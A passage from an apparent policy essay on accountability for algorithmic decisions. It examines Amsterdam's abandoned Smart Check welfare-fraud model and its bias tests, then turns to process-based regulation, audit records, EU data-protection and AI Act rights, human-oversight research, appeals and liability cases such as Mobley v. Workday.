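Smart Check's safeguards covered nearly everything that guides to responsible AI recommend. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city carried out privacy and human rights assessments. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.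 According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, staff would check every flag and be trained not to trust the model too much.

The city dropped some variables, including age, because of objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. But the council still considered the project disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it called for the project to end, but the city continued.

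### The bias tests and the pilot

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

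A different measure would have given the opposite result. Among applicants the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but another city could have passed or failed the same model by choosing a different measure.

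The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, about 3,400 past investigations, so that it learned more from some records than from others. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the association in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application.

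In tests, the correction worked for nationality. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and the city's internal tests found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also increased the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

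| | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones | Almost no difference | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often |
| Sex | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women | Difference remained | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men |
| Compared with caseworkers | More biased against vulnerable groups | More accurate | Flagged more people, with little or no improvement in finding faulty applications |

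The training data seems to be one cause of the extra flags. More than half of its cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in 12. A pilot of this size could raise serious concern about bias, but it could hardly settle whether the model was biased.

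The city's own account is more favourable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists published more evidence for their account, including data and code, but they depended on city officials to run their tests. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to the officials, who returned the totals. When the officials repeated parts of their own earlier analysis, they could not fully reproduce it.

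Accounts of the pilot's design conflict. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The Lighthouse Reports methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the pilot lacked its most important comparison, and nobody can be sure how caseworkers would have handled the same applications.

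The accounts agree that the city stopped because it had made preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead and could not be certain that the model met that condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, recommended ending it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

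### Two readings of the same failure

De Zwart argues that Amsterdam used every tool available and still went ahead with something it should never have tried, which he sees as proof that good procedure cannot fix a bad idea. Much of the evidence supports him. None of the assessments or approvals predicted what happened in the pilot, and the people who objected most strongly were benefit recipients, who had no power to stop it. If the city had skipped the pilot and adopted the model after the reweighting, it could have shown any critic a full set of favourable documents.

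The public register shows how such documents can mislead. In September 2025, almost two years after the alderman's decision, the Algorithm Register entry correctly listed Smart Check as out of use. But it still stated that the model judged applications better than staff and treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry did not mention that the city had failed to rule out discrimination.

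Defenders of process can reply that the pilot was part of the process too. The city had decided beforehand what it would measure, tried the system on real applications, and gave the results to a politician who could end the project and would take the blame if it went wrong. He ended it after fewer than 1,600 applications. The laboratories in the DNA study had no result that would count as failure and no rule for when to stop.

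Comparison with other governments also favours the defenders. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Outsiders had to find the problem in Rotterdam's system after it was in use, while Amsterdam found its own in tests that put some applicants through unnecessary investigations. Such tests are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service's system, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the AI that public bodies use.

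Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was also uneasy about the decision because stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times. So Amsterdam held the software to a standard it did not apply to its staff. The city was right to stop a system it couldn't show to be fair or effective, but the applicants whom caseworkers wrongly investigate deserved the same attention.

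### Where process rules have improved results

The strongest evidence for process rules comes from outside AI. A regulator who wants a factory to pollute less can tell it which equipment to install or set a limit on its emissions. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), analyse a third approach, in which the regulator requires the factory to study its own operations and plan how to reduce its pollution. The factory chooses the goals and the methods. Impact assessments and internal audits of AI work in much the same way.

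Coglianese and Lazer conclude from case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that this approach can work when firms differ greatly and the regulator has difficulty monitoring results. One rule about equipment would not suit both a paint factory and a microchip plant, and their own engineers know best where each wastes chemicals. But they also warn that the approach demands more of regulators, who must intervene at several stages of production and decide what good management means.

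Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the approach on a large scale. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear compared changes at those subject to the rules with changes at the others. Plants under the rules reduced their toxic releases more, and were more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place, even though the rules set no limit on releases. This is good evidence that paperwork can change what an organisation does.

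*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution-prevention programmes and a 1990 federal law, also found that such measures can affect releases. But it points out that plants report their own releases, and that what they report may depend on whether a regulator can verify it. A plant could therefore appear cleaner because it had changed its estimates rather than its methods. Bennear's finding about changes in operations makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

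Aviation has a better record, but the reason for it is less certain. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Airlines follow detailed procedures for maintenance, training and incident reporting. They also have better engines and navigation than they did in the 1970s, so the figures can't show how much the procedures contributed.

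Aviation's processes have failed too. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But nobody could overlook the crashes or describe them as expected. Independent investigators looked for the cause, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash.

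### Conditions for AI

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that management-based rules suit AI better than fixed requirements. They compare such rules to a leash, which leaves room to move but protects other people only if someone holds it firmly. The examples from chemicals and aviation suggest what holding it firmly involves.

To tell whether a rule works, somebody has to record the harm it is meant to reduce. Bennear could study the state programmes because plants reported the quantities they released, and plane crashes are public. This is a problem for Coglianese and Lazer's advice, because a regulator who can't easily monitor results also can't easily tell whether the planning is working. With AI the problem is often smaller than it looks. A crime laboratory can test its analysts on mixtures of DNA from known people. A benefits office learns from each completed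 investigation whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

The organisation also needs a reason to act on what it finds. A factory that studies its operations may discover that it is throwing away chemicals it has paid for, so the plan can save it money. A benefits office has less to gain from studying its suspensions carefully, because it may discover that it owes people arrears. A rule that only requires the office to look will probably achieve less than the toxic-chemical laws did.

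Finally, a bad result has to lead to a decision by someone who can stop the system. Amsterdam's alderman had that power and used it, whereas ASB 018 leaves each laboratory to decide what its errors mean. A rule for the benefits office could cap the share of honest claimants among those it suspends, require a trial in which payments continue, and have someone outside the project decide whether to proceed. The office would find this rule harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because it would have to count the honest people it had flagged.

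## Records, explanation and appeal for the individual decision

The benefits office can learn how often it is wrong by counting the honest people it has flagged, but an applicant it wrongly flagged still needs somebody to correct her case. She needs records of what happened to her claim, reasons she can dispute, a reviewer who can restore her payments, and compensation for what the mistake cost her. The law already provides some of these.

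### Records that reconstruct one decision

English courts review officials' decisions without direct access to the officials' thinking. They ask whether an official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones, and made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply this approach to software. They call a system reviewable if the people responsible for it keep records, from the first plans to any later investigation, that let others examine both single decisions and the whole process. A court could then usually review a decision without an explanation of the model's calculations, by looking at which facts the designers chose as inputs, what the office entered about the claimant, and what the caseworker did with the result.

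Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For the applicant, the office would need records like these.

| Stage | Records | What a tribunal could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Reasons for buying the score, the impact assessment, the contract | Whether the office meant the score to select claims for checking or to justify suspensions, and whether it can demand the developer's records |
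| Model building | Source and labels of the training data, choice of inputs, test results, approvals | Whether anyone tested the score on people with irregular earnings |
| Decision-making | Software version, data entered, score of 0.78, cut-off of 0.75, what the caseworker saw and did, the letter, the date of suspension | Whether the data about her were correct, and whether the caseworker had any ground except the flag |
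| Investigation | Findings, earlier audits and complaints, corrections, what the office disclosed and to whom | Whether the office already knew of the problem, and whether it removed the flag after clearing her |

Records of a decision have to describe what staff did, because this often differs from what the manual prescribes. If the manual tells caseworkers to check payroll data before suspending payments, a copy of it is no evidence that a particular caseworker did so. A log showing that she suspended the payments 40 seconds after opening the flag would be good evidence that she didn't check.

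Organisations sometimes lack such records because nobody realised they would matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". But if organisations recorded everything, a tribunal could miss the one important entry among thousands, and a detailed file on every claimant would tempt the police and be dangerous if it leaked. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend choosing records for the people who will use them, such as a tribunal that may need every input or an applicant who may need one clear page.

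English judicial review has a drawback as a model for her, because courts mostly check whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was. A court might cancel the suspension because the caseworker considered only the flag, but the office could then follow the proper steps and suspend her again. She would do better before a tribunal that can decide the facts itself and find that she told the truth.

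### Audit trails and AI agents

The tribunal also has to trust records that the office itself keeps. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a chronological record that reveals tampering and includes approvals and waivers as well as technical events. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, which instructions it had, and who had approved them. That information is often scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

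A common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a short code calculated from its own contents and the code of the entry before it. If someone at the office later changed the applicant's score from 0.74 to 0.78, the code for that entry would no longer match, and neither would any later one. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so an outsider should hold a copy of a recent one. The codes can reveal only changes made after an entry was written, so they can't detect a caseworker who recorded a check that never took place.

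The six kinds of record that Solozobov wants for every decision cover:

- the context, including the data available at the time;
- the logic, such as the model version and any rules;
- the connections to other systems;
- indicators of the decision's quality;
- any human override;
- the time, with a code to reveal tampering.

An organisation could keep a basic record of every decision and a full one where more is at stake. But nobody can tell even from a full record whether a human reviewer thought about the case or just clicked "confirm", and that matters to the applicant.

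AI agents make each part harder to record. Suppose the office replaced the score with three agents, one to collect bank data, another to compare it with tax records, and a third to recommend what to do. In Solozobov's analysis, such a system has no single moment of decision, several companies hold its records, and nobody is clearly responsible for the combined result. The additions he proposes to the record are untested. The office could avoid some of the difficulty by barring agents from suspending payments and requiring any person who suspends one to record the evidence for doing so.

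Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. The developer of a fraud score therefore has more freedom over what to log. Developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months may be too short, since HMRC was still revising decisions in July 2026 about payments it had suspended by October 2025.

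The logging duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, delays it as the Commission had proposed, citing late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, the main rules for high-risk systems, including the logging duty in Article 12, will apply to uses such as benefits decisions from 2 December 2027.

### Reasons the applicant can dispute

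European data protection law gives some people a right to reasons. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

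The word "solely" seemed to exempt any organisation whose staff took the last step. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had ruled the other way, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would not have known enough to explain it.

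The flagged applicant could use this ruling, because her caseworker relied on the flag alone. If the caseworker had first examined her bank statements and found a real discrepancy, Article 22 would probably not apply. She would also need it less, because she could answer a specific allegation.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

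At the benefits office, the applicant might learn from this kind of explanation that her score would have been 0.61 if she had received the same yearly earnings in equal monthly amounts. She could then send contracts showing that her work is seasonal. But she would not learn from the explanation whether people with irregular earnings commit more fraud.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, so the office would have to explain what part the score played. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the July amendment did not postpone, which include Article 86, began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the developer's duty to supply the information the office would need. It is therefore doubtful whether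 anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Both laws also let governments restrict these rights, and a fraud department may argue that explanations teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. That argument could justify keeping the exact cut-off secret, but it is a poor reason not to tell an honest claimant which fact about her looked wrong, since the office has to ask her about it anyway.

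### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Many of these rules depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow some mistaken advice and override some good advice. Green also warned that promising human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

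Later experiments support the first part of this argument, at least in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

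Explanations may not help people much in spotting a model's mistakes. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model. It still fell by 9 points when they also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, which should have revealed its mistake. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

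Some evidence points the other way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-welfare tool to display some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Like the university admissions officers whom scores barely influenced, these staff had information besides the score.

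Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. This is a reason to give reviewers evidence that the software lacks. A caseworker who sees only a score of 0.78 has no basis for rejecting it, but the applicant's bank statements might provide one.

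The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for instance by making their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. At the benefits office, a second caseworker could read the file and record a view before seeing the score. The office could also put cases with known mistakes into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, which would provide the evidence Green demands that a particular form of oversight works.

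### Who appeals and who wins

Even a good reviewer can't help people who never ask for a review. Some of the best figures on how often people appeal come from American health insurance, although many of the decisions involve no AI. According to KFF, a health policy organisation, private Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold through HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed their decision in 44% of the appeals.

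The success rate of appeals can differ from the error rate across all decisions, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth confuses the two. It alleges that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care, has a 90% error rate because 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%, depending on how many of the 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

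In Michigan, officials took the rare step of reviewing past decisions without waiting for appeals. The state's unemployment agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that its software had made automatically between 2013 and 2015, and 93% were wrong. Human involvement had helped, but about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part were still wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

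Winning an appeal may also change nothing for anyone else. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was claiming. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled from 2017 that such averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people couldn't cite them.

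A tribunal that upholds the applicant's appeal should therefore be able to make the office look for similar cases. If the records contain the software version and the reason for each flag, the office can find everyone version 2.1 flagged for irregular earnings. Honest claimants who were too ill, busy or frightened to appeal would then benefit from her case.

### Liability for the harm

Restored payments would not cover the late-rent charges the applicant ran up. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective (it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

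Several of its rules address difficulties that Nissenbaum and Matthias described. A developer can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the damage, the developer remains liable for all of it. Courts assessing a product must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so learning does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

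The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant records. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

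The applicant would probably get nothing, however, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if the suspension made her ill. A suspended payment or a late-rent charge doesn't qualify on its own, and neither does discrimination.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products first marketed or used after 8 December. Version 2.1 of the fraud score, released in March 2026, falls under the old rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress.

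A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped her more. It covered fault-based claims and was not limited to the kinds of damage that product liability covers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People with purely financial losses still depend on national law.

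In the United States, the main test of a developer's liability for decisions about individuals is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued the company in February 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of the employers, because it was plausible that they had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If this theory succeeds, a developer can't avoid liability simply because its customers are the employers.

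In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring the age claim collectively, and more than 15,000 have joined. Columbus' BIN 1230, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), reports that the plaintiffs asked for a wider class action on 14 September 2026. They allege that the software puts women, disabled people, Black applicants and the over-40s at a disadvantage. The court has already rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

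Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says employers made the decisions and that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted or screened them. It adds that the data handed over in the case do not include age, and that applicants had similar experiences with the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027.

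Workday may be right that many of these people never received a score. But applicants can't see which features an employer has switched on, so they depend on records that Workday and its customers hold. Logging each score and notifying the applicant would have made it clear early on who belonged in the case. This would have protected Workday from unfounded claims and helped applicants with valid ones.

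### Cost, burden and proof

Records and reviews cost money. If the office flags 1,350 of 10,000 claims and a caseworker spends half an hour on each before anyone suspends payments, the checks take 675 hours, or 18 weeks of one person's time. That is a real expense for an office that bought the software to save on staff. But at the error rates assumed earlier, 950 of those claimants are honest, and each wrongful suspension also leads to letters, phone calls and appeals. The office could save money by keeping full records only for flagged claims and a random sample of the others, whereas cutting the checks would mostly shift the cost to claimants.

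Appeals also burden claimants, because the person with the least time and money has to correct the organisation's mistake. Cobbe and colleagues similarly criticise proposals to teach the public how models work, since people often have no choice about being judged by them. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect can shift some of this burden to the organisation. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that officials could end disability benefits without a full hearing first. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. These factors favour checking the applicant's flag before acting on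 it, because the applicant needs the money for rent and the flag is more likely to be wrong than right.

The office can still use an accurate log to defend a wrong decision. Better logging can't solve this, because no record of the software's work can establish whether the applicant told the truth. But if the office has to justify the suspension, and the log contains no reason except the flag, the office has failed to prove its case. The tribunal can then restore her payments without making her prove that she told the truth.
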